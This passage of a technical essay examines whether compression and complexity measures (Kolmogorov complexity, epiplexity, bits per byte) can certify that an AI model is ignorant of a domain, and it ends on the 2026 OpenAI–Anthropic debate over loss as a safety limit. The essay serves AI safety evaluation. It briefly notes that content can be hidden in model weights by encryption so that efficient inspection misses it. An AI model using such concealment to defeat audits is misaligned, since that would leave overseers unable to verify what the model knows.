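Call a string lucky for M if M shortens it by k bits or more compared with the code that P provides, which means that K(x|M) ≤ −log₂ P(x) − k. Rearranging gives

P(x) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ · 2^(−K(x|M))

Now add this up over all lucky strings. The left side becomes the probability of drawing a lucky string. The right side is at most 2⁻ᵏ, by Kraft's inequality. So with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ the string is not lucky, and K(x|M) is greater than −log₂ P(x) − k. The two-part code supplies the other half, K(x) ≤ K(P) − log₂ P(x) + O(1), where O(1) is a constant that depends only on the programming language. Subtracting K(x|M) from K(x) makes the log₂ P(x) terms cancel, and the result is that

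I(x:M) ≤ K(P) + k + O(1)

except with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. With k = 20, the exception has a chance of less than one in a million.

### Ignorance of the sample and ignorance of the law

The term K(P) is a problem for this bound, which otherwise looks like what the developers wanted. The bound holds for models of any size and for programs with unlimited running time, and it has an explicit error rate.

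Suppose that the law of human choice takes 3,000 bits to state, and that we collect 100,000 new choice records after training, from people the model has never encountered. With k = 20, the bound is 3,020 bits plus the constant. A model that had somehow stored all these records would save 83,000 bits, and under the bound the chance of that is about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰. A model that knows the whole law saves 3,000 bits, and a model that knows nothing about people saves none. Both savings are within the bound, so the bound cannot distinguish these two models.

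This follows from the derivation, which assumed that the draw was independent of M but did not restrict how much information M contains about P. M could contain a perfect copy of P and every step would still hold. If we condition both sides on P, the K(P) term disappears and the bound becomes k + O(1), so someone who already knows P learns almost nothing more about these particular people from M.

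The bound is therefore best suited to claims about contingent facts, such as passwords, private records or the results of an unpublished experiment. It may help somewhat with pathogens, where specific facts matter, but it gives almost no help with manipulation, where the concern is knowledge of general rules.

One could try to apply the bound a level higher, by treating the laws of human psychology as a draw from a wider distribution Q over the psychologies a species might have had. If M is independent of that draw, then I(P:M) is at most K(Q) + k + O(1), with the same error rate. This would bound knowledge of the law itself. However, we have seen only one human psychology, so it is hard to say what Q is, and M would be independent of the draw only if its training data contained no trace of people.

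### Evidence in place of proof

A developer may reasonably reply that proof is unnecessary, since engineers certify aircraft without it. Modern cryptography depends on the conjecture that certain functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which people trust largely because so many attacks have failed. Chaitin similarly concluded from his theorem that mathematicians could adopt new axioms because they fit the evidence, as physicists do, and gave the example of number theorists who relied on the unproved Riemann hypothesis.

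I think this reply is right but limited. Chaitin's theorem shows that almost all true lower bounds on complexity are unprovable, so the lack of a proof is no evidence that a particular bound is false. The unprovable claim is also stronger than safety requires, because it covers programs with unlimited running time. Limiting the running time makes the search finite, but it would still take far too long to carry out.

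But the quality of the evidence varies widely. For coin tosses, the evidence is a known process with a known error rate. Bienvenu and colleagues show that one can safely add statements about the complexity of random strings to arithmetic as new axioms, because the chance of ever adding a false one stays within a limit set in advance. They also show that this method does not help prove a statement chosen beforehand. If the method proves such a statement with a probability above the limit, the statement was already provable without the new axioms. An ignorance claim about a named model and a fixed corpus is chosen beforehand, so the method does not help prove it.

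Independence also gives evidence with an error rate, but this evidence mostly helps the critic. Finzi and colleagues describe a statistical test of whether a string was drawn at random, based on how far it falls short of maximum complexity. The same idea works with M. If someone uses M to encode x in k fewer bits than P allows, then either an event of probability at most 2⁻ᵏ has occurred or M was not independent of x. The probability of saving 30 bits by chance is at most about one in a billion, so the natural conclusion is that the training data included the corpus or something derived from it. Failing to find a saving has no such error rate, because a better program might still find one.

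For the laws of a domain, developers' evidence of ignorance is usually that people looked for the knowledge and did not find it. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the search succeeds when the knowledge is there. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the model knows the law, and the search never gives a false alarm. If the search finds the law in 90% of models that know it, a failed search lowers the probability to 9%. If it finds the law in only 20% of them, the probability is still 44%. Chaitin's theorem doesn't affect either figure. A report of a failed search is therefore of little use unless it estimates how often the search succeeds on models that have the knowledge.

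Even good evidence of ignorance is provisional, unlike the critic's file, because one new file could overturn it. Developers therefore need considerably stronger evidence to publish a model's weights than to keep the model on their own servers.

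## What changes when computation is limited

A program with unlimited time can extract information that no real observer could. The psychology textbook encrypted in a model's weights is one example. The 256-bit encryption key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

The same problem arises in board games such as Go, where nothing is secret. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, with no records of human games. Given unlimited time, a short program could work out perfect Go by search from a text file containing only the rules, so by conditional complexity the file contains at least as much knowledge of the game as AlphaZero's trained Go network. But nobody could run that search, because Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions.

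Finzi and colleagues use chess to ask where the information in a trained network comes from. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training program is short, yet the network has tens of millions of weights. By Kolmogorov's measure, the network adds almost no information to the rules and the program, because a short program could repeat the whole training run. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the computation itself produced the information, at least for any observer without enough compute to repeat it.

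Human behaviour may resemble Go on a much larger scale. If people are physical systems and the laws of physics are short, a short program could simulate the universe from its beginning and print what happens at a given place and time. About 820 bits would be enough to specify any place and time in the history of the observable universe, down to the smallest lengths and times physicists consider meaningful. If physics is random, the program must also list the chance events that led to human beings, and nobody knows how long that list would be. If the whole description is short, then even a model that has read only physics textbooks, such as Hubinger's STEM AI, counts as knowing psychology. Finzi and colleagues accept that far simpler programs of this kind might exist for natural data, but reply that no physical observer could run them, so in practice the data contain a lot of structure that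 an observer has to learn.

### Limiting the running time

The simplest repair is to limit how long the program may run. K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x and t is a function fixed in advance, such as n². Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, has no fixed limit but adds a charge for time. Liu and Pass (2021), in *On the Possibility of Basing Cryptography on EXP ≠ BPP*, write it as

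Kt(x) = min { |p| + ⌈log₂ t⌉ },

where the minimum covers every program p and every number of steps t such that p prints x within t steps. Both measures have conditional versions in which the program receives M as free input.

K^t works well for Go because, with a realistic time limit, a short program can get strong moves from AlphaZero's network but not from the rules file. Levin's version is much too lenient here because it adds only the logarithm of the running time, so a search of 10¹⁷⁰ steps adds only 565 bits to the total. Trying every key to the encrypted textbook adds little more than 256 bits.

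K^t also fails on the encrypted textbook, but for a different reason. The time limit excludes a program that tries every key, but it allows one that already contains the correct key. That program is only 256 bits longer than ordinary decryption software and runs quickly. Nobody could find it, but K^t depends only on whether it exists, so the model still counts as knowing nearly all of the book.

### Separating structure from noise on a budget

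Finzi and colleagues define their measures for a source of data, X, instead of a single string. They consider programs P that can compute the probability of any possible output of the source, and also produce samples, within a time limit T. Among these programs, P* is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program and E is the average over what the source might produce. The two parts of the minimum are the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy:

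S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

This is the two-part code with a time limit and an average added. Epiplexity is the structure that an observer with time budget T can use, and time-bounded entropy is what remains unpredictable to that observer.

Suppose the 150-bit law that the 1,000 choices follow takes a lot of computation to apply. An observer with a low compute limit has to use the 20-bit rule that people take the sure option 60% of the time. The epiplexity is then 20 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 971 bits, for a total of 991. If the limit is high enough to apply the law, the epiplexity rises to 150 bits and the time-bounded entropy falls to 800, which lowers the total to 950. Raising the limit can never increase the total, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one.

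The average over the source matters most for pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed of k bits into n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses, except with a tiny advantage ε. "Efficient" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an efficient observer the output G of such a generator satisfies

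n − 2 − nε < H(G) ≤ n + c

S(G) ≤ c + nε

for a constant c. To such an observer, the output is almost pure noise and has almost no structure. Other measures give very different results. The table assumes a seed of 256 bits, an output of one million bits, a generator program of 5,000 bits and a running time of a billion steps.

| Measure | Bits assigned to the output |
|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 256 |
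| K, and K^t if t allows a billion steps | at most about 5,260 |
| Levin's Kt | at most about 5,290 |
| Time-bounded entropy | about 1,000,000 |
| Epiplexity | a small constant |

The proof turns any efficient program for encoding strings into a test, which a string passes if the program encodes it in n − t bits or fewer. By the counting argument, coin tosses pass with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ, so pseudorandom strings pass with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε. Adding up these probabilities for every t from 1 to n limits the average saving to about 1 + nε bits. A program that treats every string as coin tosses achieves a total of n + c, so the best program's total is no larger. The entropy accounts for nearly all of that total, which gives the bound on epiplexity.

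Fortnow (2026) gives a matching result for trained models in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* If an efficiently computable model fits pseudorandom data at least as well as coin tossing does, and never gives an outcome an absurdly small probability, then its predictions must be almost identical to those of coin tossing. Fortnow treats the weights as advice supplied to the program, so the result holds however long training took.

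The encrypted textbook is protected in the same way if the average includes the keys. Suppose the developer draws a new key for each copy of the model, and the tester has to fix the decoding program beforehand. If the encryption is secure, no efficient program can extract anything from the encrypted text, so the weights don't make the book any easier to predict. But if the book, the weights and the key are all fixed before the minimum is taken, a program containing the key again achieves the minimum. A time limit therefore removes the book from the model's knowledge only if the work of finding the program also counts. The definition of epiplexity leaves that work out, but estimates include it in practice because they use only programs obtained by training.

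Sophistication is the length of the structural part of a string's shortest description. Finzi and colleagues show that the obvious way to add a time limit to this measure gives all single strings about the same sophistication. A small interpreter with a timeout can serve as the structural part for every string, and everything else then moves into the data part.

### What the domain would add to a particular model

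Conditional epiplexity, S_T(X|M), is the length of the best program when the program also receives a fixed model M as input. Of the existing formulas, it comes closest to measuring what a domain would still add to a given model. Finzi and colleagues suggest using it to find the most useful additional data for a pretrained language model, but they don't pursue the idea. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a simulator of market crises. A risk model can learn a great deal from the simulator, but if it already has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated prices given that code can fall sharply.

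For the 1,000 choices, S_T(X) is 150 bits. If M contains the law in a usable form, a program of perhaps 30 bits can use it, so S_T(X|M) is 30 bits. If M contains no information about people, S_T(X|M) stays at 150 bits.

Unfortunately, conditional epiplexity can also rise when a model knows more. Suppose that the law takes 3,000 bits and that M supplies 2,900 of them. Without M, the law is too long to be worth stating for 1,000 records, so the best program treats the choices as coin tosses, with an epiplexity near zero and an entropy of 1,000 bits. With M, a program of 100 bits can complete the law and reduce the entropy to 800. The epiplexity has gone up from zero to 100 because of what M knows. A tester should therefore look at the drop in the total,

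[S_T(X) + H_T(X)] − [S_T(X|M) + H_T(X|M)],

which is 100 bits here. This difference can't fall below zero by more than a constant if the budget also covers reading M, because the program can always ignore M. It is the natural counterpart of I(x:M) for an observer with a budget.

Without a time limit, I(x:M) is symmetric, so the model saves as many bits on the corpus as the corpus saves on the model. The time-bounded measure doesn't inherit this symmetry. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) cites a proof by Longpré and Mocas that symmetry fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist. These functions, which modern cryptography relies on, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, an observer with limited time can easily predict the product of two large primes from the primes, but predicting the primes from the product is believed to be hard. Finzi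 and colleagues prove a similar result for time-bounded entropy. A tester who wants to know what M reveals about people therefore has to measure how many bits M saves on the corpus.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) instead defines epiplexity as the mutual information between an agent's internal state and its environment. This describes the system directly, but it requires a variable that specifies the environment's hidden structure. A designed benchmark can supply this variable, but no such variable exists for human psychology. Where the variable isn't available, the paper proposes using description lengths like those above.

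### Estimates from training runs

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. A network with billions of weights may have learned from only a few examples, so the size of the stored weights would greatly overstate the information in them. Finzi and colleagues instead describe the training run that produced the weights.

The quicker estimate comes from prequential coding, which encodes each batch of data before the model trains on it. The estimate is the area between the curve of loss against amount of data and the curve's final level. If the loss on human choices falls in a straight line from 1 bit to 0.8 over the first 10,000 records and then stays there, the area is 1,000 bits. Random data give almost no area because the loss never falls, and very simple data give little because it falls at once. The method isn't rigorous, because it subtracts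 one upper bound from another, which doesn't give a bound, and because it relies on the symmetry of information, which fails under a time limit.

The more rigorous method trains a student model on data that the student itself generates. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe how it works:

1. The student produces numbered candidate batches, using a random number generator whose seed the sender and receiver share.
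2. A teacher model, which has trained on real data, selects one of them by a rule that makes the selected batch a fair sample from the teacher's own distribution.
3. The sender transmits only the number of the selected batch, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.

The receiver can rebuild the student in this way without having the teacher. The message for each batch takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's samples with the student's predictions. If the teacher gives the favoured option a probability of 75.7% and the student gives it 50%, the divergence is 0.2 bits per choice. A batch of 1,000 choices then takes about 200 bits, plus about 20 bits of overhead. Once the two models agree, further batches take very few bits, however unpredictable the choices are.

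Qiu and colleagues tested the method on networks with 100 million weights, where it used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than encoding the data directly. Larger networks needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. But the code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher. The code also never gets shorter as training continues, so it still includes whatever the student learned early and later forgot. A tester who used the method to show that an existing model is ignorant of a domain would therefore be measuring a copy, and might count knowledge the copy no longer has.

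Finzi and colleagues report that the student method is usually 2 to 10 times slower than the loss-curve method. The loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

### What the experiments found

The cleanest experiments use cellular automata, in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates a row of cells, each 0 or 1. Each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models learned quickly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was negligible. Rule 54 produced moving patterns that the models learned gradually, with high epiplexity and moderate entropy. All three rules are equally short, so Kolmogorov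 complexity hardly distinguishes them.

For natural data, they compared five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, using models of up to 160 million weights. Text had the most epiplexity and images had the least. Over 99% of the information in the images was noise. They also derived a formula for larger datasets from published loss curves. For a trillion tokens of text, when compute is plentiful, it gives about 90 billion bits of structure and about 2.7 trillion bits of noise. For a trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images, it gives about 5 billion bits of structure.

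The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained one set of models on chess games with the moves before the final position, and another set with the position before the moves. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict and raised its epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, the two sets did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the position-first models were much better at judging which side was ahead. A tester therefore has to fix the order and format of a domain corpus as well as its contents.

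A limited learner can also acquire knowledge that the source of the data never used. The writer of a murder mystery may choose the murderer first, while a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the clues. Finzi and colleagues imitated this by hiding up to five bits of the starting row and training models to predict rule 30's output four steps later. The more bits they hid, the more structure the models learned, although the rule stayed the same. So a model may contain a lot of knowledge even if a simple process produced its training data.

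More compute usually reveals more structure, but not always. In another experiment with rule 54, the best models at first learned more shortcuts about the moving patterns as the compute budget grew, and epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain budget, models that wrote out the intermediate steps did better, probably because they had learned to apply the rule repeatedly, and epiplexity fell sharply. Perfect Go would presumably show the same fall, but only with more compute than anyone will ever have. Low epiplexity can therefore mean that the observer has too little compute to find the structure, or enough to replace it with something simpler.

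Epiplexity measures how much structure there is, regardless of subject, so whether it predicts performance on new tasks is an empirical question. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) reports that epiplexity correlated with average accuracy on seven tasks across models trained on five kinds of text (r = 0.88, p = 0.05). That is only five data points, and the result barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paper also introduces a method that chooses training data to raise epiplexity as quickly as possible. A model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way averaged 43.3% on a set of tasks, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier method and 42.2% with no selection. With 124 million weights, the lead over the earlier method was only 0.1 points, less than the variation between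 training runs. These results modestly support the idea that epiplexity tracks reusable knowledge, but they don't test whether it can show that a model lacks knowledge of a particular domain.

### Why no efficient test finds all the structure

A time limit makes the search for the shortest program finite, but an efficient way to find that program may not exist. Liu and Pass (2020) prove in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that for some polynomial p, every efficient randomised algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, once n is large enough. The theorem holds for any polynomial time limit t(n) ≥ (1+δ)n, where δ is a positive constant.

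The proof of one half of the equivalence uses pseudorandom generators. A generator's outputs have low K^t because a short program containing the seed prints them quickly. Strings of coin tosses almost always have high K^t. An efficient algorithm that always computed K^t would therefore distinguish pseudorandom strings from random ones and break every generator. An algorithm that is right on most strings might still fail on pseudorandom ones, because they are so rare. Liu and Pass therefore build a generator whose outputs are spread widely enough that such an algorithm can't be wrong on most of them.

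The other half builds a one-way function out of K^t. The function takes a length and a program, cuts the program to that length, runs it for t steps, and returns the length and the output. Anyone who could reverse this function could find the shortest program that prints a given string by trying each length in turn. So if K^t is hard to compute, the function must be hard to reverse.

A simple guess at K^t is also hard to improve on. For a random million-bit string, guessing that K^t is one million is within about 20 bits of the true value for all but about one string in a million. Liu and Pass show that an efficient algorithm even slightly better than this kind of guess would break one-way functions. The guess is useless to a tester because it fails on exactly the rare strings that have structure.

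If cryptography works, no efficient test can find all the structure in every string. This theorem doesn't establish how much structure can be found in a particular model or corpus. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates it and notes that it concerns uniformly random inputs, whereas text about people and the weights of a trained network are far from random. Ordinary training finds a great deal of structure in both. The theorem does rule out a general method for certifying that no structure is left to find. Cryptographic methods can also hide content in a model's weights from efficient inspection.

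### Naming the budget

To be supportable, a claim that a model is ignorant of a domain must therefore include a limit on computation. One such claim is that nobody with the weights M and at most T operations can use M to save more than b bits on the domain corpus. The T operations should include the search for a decoding program and any further training, because otherwise the encrypted textbook counts as known. The claim must also specify what data the observer has. The fine-tuning that restored knowledge of viral proteins with little compute used the missing proteins, so an observer without them could not have done it.

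The compute budget T has to allow for growth in what observers can run. If the compute that a given sum buys doubles every year, an observer who can afford 10²¹ operations today will be able to afford 10²⁴ in ten years. The formula that Finzi and colleagues derive for text suggests that when compute is scarce, a thousandfold increase multiplies the structure an observer can extract by about 3.7. Better algorithms would have a similar effect without new hardware. A developer who keeps a model on private servers can repeat the tests as budgets grow and withdraw the model if the claim fails, but one who publishes the weights has to choose T for the most capable observer who will ever hold a copy.

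## Measuring knowledge by how well a model compresses text from the domain

The smallest useful compute budget is enough for the model to read the domain corpus once. The tester then adds up the bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions. The tester doesn't search for clever programs or train the model further, so the test takes little more compute than running the model. Developers compute the same quantity throughout pretraining, because it is the loss they are trying to reduce.

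### From probabilities to bits per byte

The tester first fixes the corpus x. She should publish it, or a cryptographic hash of it, before anyone runs the model, so that nobody can later drop passages that gave an unwelcome result. She then chooses a prompt, which is the text given to the model before the corpus. The prompt can be empty or a line that introduces a chapter from a psychology textbook.

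The model reads the corpus without writing anything, and at each position the tester records the probability that it gave to the token that actually follows. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to the fourth. If xᵢ is the i-th token, the code length is

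C_M(x) = −Σᵢ log₂ p_M(xᵢ | prompt, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A document too long for the model to read at once has to be split into overlapping pieces, because the first tokens of each piece have little context and take more bits to encode.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the corpus is just the phrase "losses loom larger than gains", a common summary of how people weigh the two. M was trained on some psychology text, and the reference model R was not.

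| Token | Probability from M | Bits | Probability from R | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| losses | 1/4096 | 12 | 1/4096 | 12 |
| loom | 1/1024 | 10 | 1/4096 | 12 |
| larger | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| than | 0.93 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.1 |
| gains | 1/2 | 1 | 1/32 | 5 |
| Total | | 24.1 | | 32.1 |

Subtracting M's total from R's gives a measured saving of 8 bits, and half of it comes from the last word.

Testers usually divide the total number of bits by the number of bytes in the text. Computers store each English letter or space as one byte, so the phrase has 29 bytes, and M needs 0.83 bits per byte while R needs 1.11. Averages per token are harder to compare because each family of models has its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. If M's tokeniser split "losses" in two, M could still need 24.1 bits in total, but its average would drop from 4.8 bits per token to 4.0. Dividing a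 published loss in nats per token by 0.693, and then by the average number of bytes per token, converts it to bits per byte. At 4.5 bytes per token, a loss of 2 nats per token is 0.64 bits per byte. Bits per byte are still comparable only on the same text, since many other scripts take two or three bytes per letter.

### What the subtraction can establish

As with the choice records, a decoding program and an arithmetic-coded message are enough to rebuild the corpus from M, so

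K(x|M) ≤ C_M(x) + c

The constant c covers the decoding program, the prompt, the length of the text and the couple of bits that arithmetic coding adds. It includes the prompt because the receiver needs it too. If the prompt contained the first chapter of a textbook, the second chapter would take far fewer bits to encode, but the saving would come from the prompt rather than the model. If the tester tries 1,000 prompts from a published list and keeps the best, c only has to include the 10 bits that give that prompt's number on the list.

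A short code is therefore solid evidence that the corpus can be described in that many bits with M's help. The measured saving over R is much less reliable, because it is the difference between two upper bounds. Suppose R needs 1,000,000 bits for a corpus and M needs 800,000. A better program might encode the corpus in 750,000 bits using R alone, and if M could not reduce that further, the true saving would be zero. Or R's total might already be the best possible, while some program that uses both models needs only 100,000 bits, for a true saving of 900,000. The true saving could be anything from zero to the full million. To raise the lower end of this range, the tester would need to prove that K(x|R) is large, but by Chaitin's theorem no proof can show that it exceeds about 10,000 bits.

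In practice, testers assume that the two errors roughly cancel. This is plausible when M and R have the same design and the same kind of training, but much less plausible when only one of them is a chat assistant.

To estimate what M adds to R, Morris and colleagues encode each text with whichever model gives it the higher probability. Comparing the models' total code lengths instead can hide information that M contains and R lacks. Suppose there are 1,000 documents, and M encodes half of them in 10 fewer bits each than R, while R encodes the other half in 10 fewer bits each than M. The totals are equal, so subtracting one from the other gives a saving of zero. But someone with both models can use the better one for each document, which saves 5,000 bits compared with using R alone. Recording the choice takes one bit per document, so the net saving is 4,000 bits. (The formula that Morris and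 colleagues use leaves out the bit for recording the choice.)

### Errors from the text and from the reference model

Most of the bits in ordinary prose encode names, phrasing and the order in which the writer covers topics. If a model compresses a million bytes to 800,000 bits, at 0.8 bits per byte, and knowledge of psychology saves 3,000 bits, the total changes by less than 0.4%. An unfamiliar page layout could easily add more than that. A tester can reduce this problem by scoring only the tokens that the domain determines, such as "gains" in the phrase above, or by using data made up almost entirely of such tokens, such as records of what people chose. A tester can also use text whose writers relied on knowledge of the domain without explaining it. Knowing the vocabulary of a psychology textbook lets a model compress the textbook quite well, but helps less with the transcript of a negotiation.

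General ability has an even larger influence. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on nine datasets, three each of web text, code and miscellaneous data. Models that did well on one kind generally did well on the others, although the agreement between individual datasets was sometimes weaker. So ranking models by bits per byte on psychology text would mostly rank them by general ability.

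Contamination means that the model's training data included the test corpus. Ivanov avoided it by using only text from after each model's training cutoff. New text can still quote old text, though, and contamination is hard to check for afterwards. Morris and colleagues predict from their experiments that most modern language models were trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average document was part of it. If M was trained on the corpus, it looks more knowledgeable than it is, which is a safer error when the claim is that M is ignorant. Contamination of the reference model R is more dangerous because it can make M look ignorant regardless of what M knows. If R has memorised half the corpus and M has not, R's total falls and M's measured saving shrinks.

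The same thing happens when R has learned the domain. In their text experiments, Morris and colleagues used as R a large model from the same family as M, trained on a much larger collection that included all of M's training data. This suits their purpose of isolating memorised details, but it would make a test of ignorance fail, because a reference model that has learned psychology well cancels out M's knowledge of psychology too.

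An ignorance test needs a reference model that matches M in everything except knowledge of the domain. A much weaker model won't do, because M's better English would then count as knowledge of psychology. The closest match is a twin of M trained without the domain's documents, like the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. But the twin is a good reference only if the filtering left it ignorant of the domain, which is the same kind of claim the test is meant to check. If M is itself the filtered model, the natural comparison is with its unfiltered twin, but this can show only that M knows less than the twin, not that it knows little.

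A tester without a twin can use a second corpus as a control. Suppose M compresses geology text better than R by 0.05 bits per byte, and psychology text by 0.08. The extra 0.03 bits per byte, or 30,000 bits on a corpus of a million bytes, is a rough estimate of what M knows about psychology specifically. This assumes, without guarantee, that M's general advantage would have been the same on both subjects, and an error of 0.03 in either direction would not be surprising. The result also depends on the choice of R. A developer who wants M to look ignorant can pick a knowledgeable reference model, and a critic can pick an ignorant one. They would have to agree on R and the control corpus before the test, just as they have to agree on a programming language for I(x:M).

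### Counting bits that someone planted

The first term of the subtraction is known for one kind of data. Morris and colleagues trained small language models on sequences of tokens drawn uniformly at random. Such data contain no pattern to learn, so any bits a model saves on them must come from memorisation.

A dataset of 10,000 sequences of 64 tokens, drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, takes 7.04 million bits to write out at 11 bits per token. By the counting argument, its shortest description is almost certainly within about 20 bits of that length. If a trained model encodes the same data in 3.04 million bits, it has stored at least about 4 million bits of it. This is a lower bound because the shortest description length is no longer an estimate, and using C_M(x) in place of the smaller K(x|M) can only make the result too low.

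Morris and colleagues repeated the training with larger and larger datasets. The number of memorised bits rose, then levelled off at a capacity roughly proportional to the number of weights. A model with 1.06 million weights memorised at most about 4.0 million bits, and one with 6.86 million weights at most about 27 million. Individual models ranged from 2.9 to 4.2 bits per weight. The average was 3.83 for models that stored each weight in 32 bits and 3.51 for those that used 16, so doubling the storage added only about 0.3 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues put the overall capacity of this family of models at about 3.6 bits per weight.

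At that rate, the models in *Deep Ignorance* could each hold about 25 billion bits of memorised data, under a quarter of what their weights take up on disk. This is a large extrapolation, because the largest model in the capacity experiments had about a thousandth as many weights. The estimate also describes what ordinary training stores, and someone who deliberately hid data in the weights could store more. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't help show that a model is ignorant of a domain, because a psychology corpus of 50 million bits would fill only 0.2% of the space.

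On real text, Morris and colleagues call the difference K(x|R) − K(x|R,M) unintended memorisation and count the rest of the saving as generalisation. Models memorised text until they ran out of capacity. With more training data than that, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to learn patterns that also helped on new text. This matters when claiming that a model is ignorant of a domain, because the amount of domain text in the training data affects the kind of knowledge as well as the quantity. A model that saw only a little may have memorised it nearly word for word without learning any general law.

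Morris and colleagues also prove that if the documents in a dataset are independent of one another, the information a model holds about the whole set is at least the sum of what it holds about each document. The total can exceed that sum. For instance, suppose a model stores only the positions at which two random strings of 1,000 bits agree. It has no information about either string by itself, but it shortens the description of the pair by 1,000 bits, because the stored positions let either string be computed from the other. Testing documents one at a time can therefore miss knowledge that a test of the whole corpus would detect.

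### Verbatim text and short prompts

An older test for memorised text is to try to make the model reproduce it. Morris and colleagues object that reproduction alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because with enough effort people can get a language model to output almost any string. In the extreme case, someone can put the passage in the prompt and tell the model to repeat it.

In 2024 Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed a remedy close to Kolmogorov's definition, with the prompt as the program and the model as the computer. They search for the shortest prompt that makes the model output a given passage exactly, and count the passage as memorised if the prompt has fewer tokens than the passage. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token takes at most 17 bits to specify, so if a five-token prompt produces a 40-token passage x, K(x|M) is at most 85 bits plus a constant.

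Like a code length, this measure is only an upper bound. It also penalizes small errors more than arithmetic coding does. If the model's most probable continuation has one wrong word, the model fails to reproduce the passage, whereas the arithmetic code needs only a few extra bits at that word. A short prompt doesn't show whether the model remembered the passage or worked it out, just as the saving in bits didn't for the value of 2¹⁰⁰. The method suits specific facts whose exact text is dangerous, such as a genetic sequence. It is of little use for laws of behaviour, which have no standard wording.

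### Loss as a shared yardstick

In late 2026 two leading AI companies argued in public about how much a code length can reveal about a model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for it on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The post describes modern AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. It proposes that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Each laboratory would adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed level.

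OpenAI took the unusual step of publishing its models' log-perplexity, which is the loss in nats. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The entire advance from 0.99 to 0.76 reduced perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely options per token, only from 2.7 to 2.1.

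The test data are code from OpenAI's own codebase, held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits a line with one bend to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Pachocki's choice of loss has advantages. Loss keeps falling even when benchmark scores are near the maximum and have little room to rise. It also covers many abilities in one number, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the behavior that earned a reward is strengthened.

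Loss per token also depends on the tokeniser. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the graph may not correct for a new tokeniser that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, a model with the same knowledge would go from 0.90 to 0.99 nats per token, a change slightly larger than the whole gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. Another criticism was that recent models train more on code, so testing them on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov's results suggest that this may not matter much, since the choice between code and other text hardly affected the conclusions about open models.

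### Equal loss and unequal ability

In Anthropic's December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

To show how much this leaves out, Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the index combines many benchmarks into one score. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which describes Kaplan's charts. Loss is comparable only between models from the same company, because the two companies measure it on different data and in different units.

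| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
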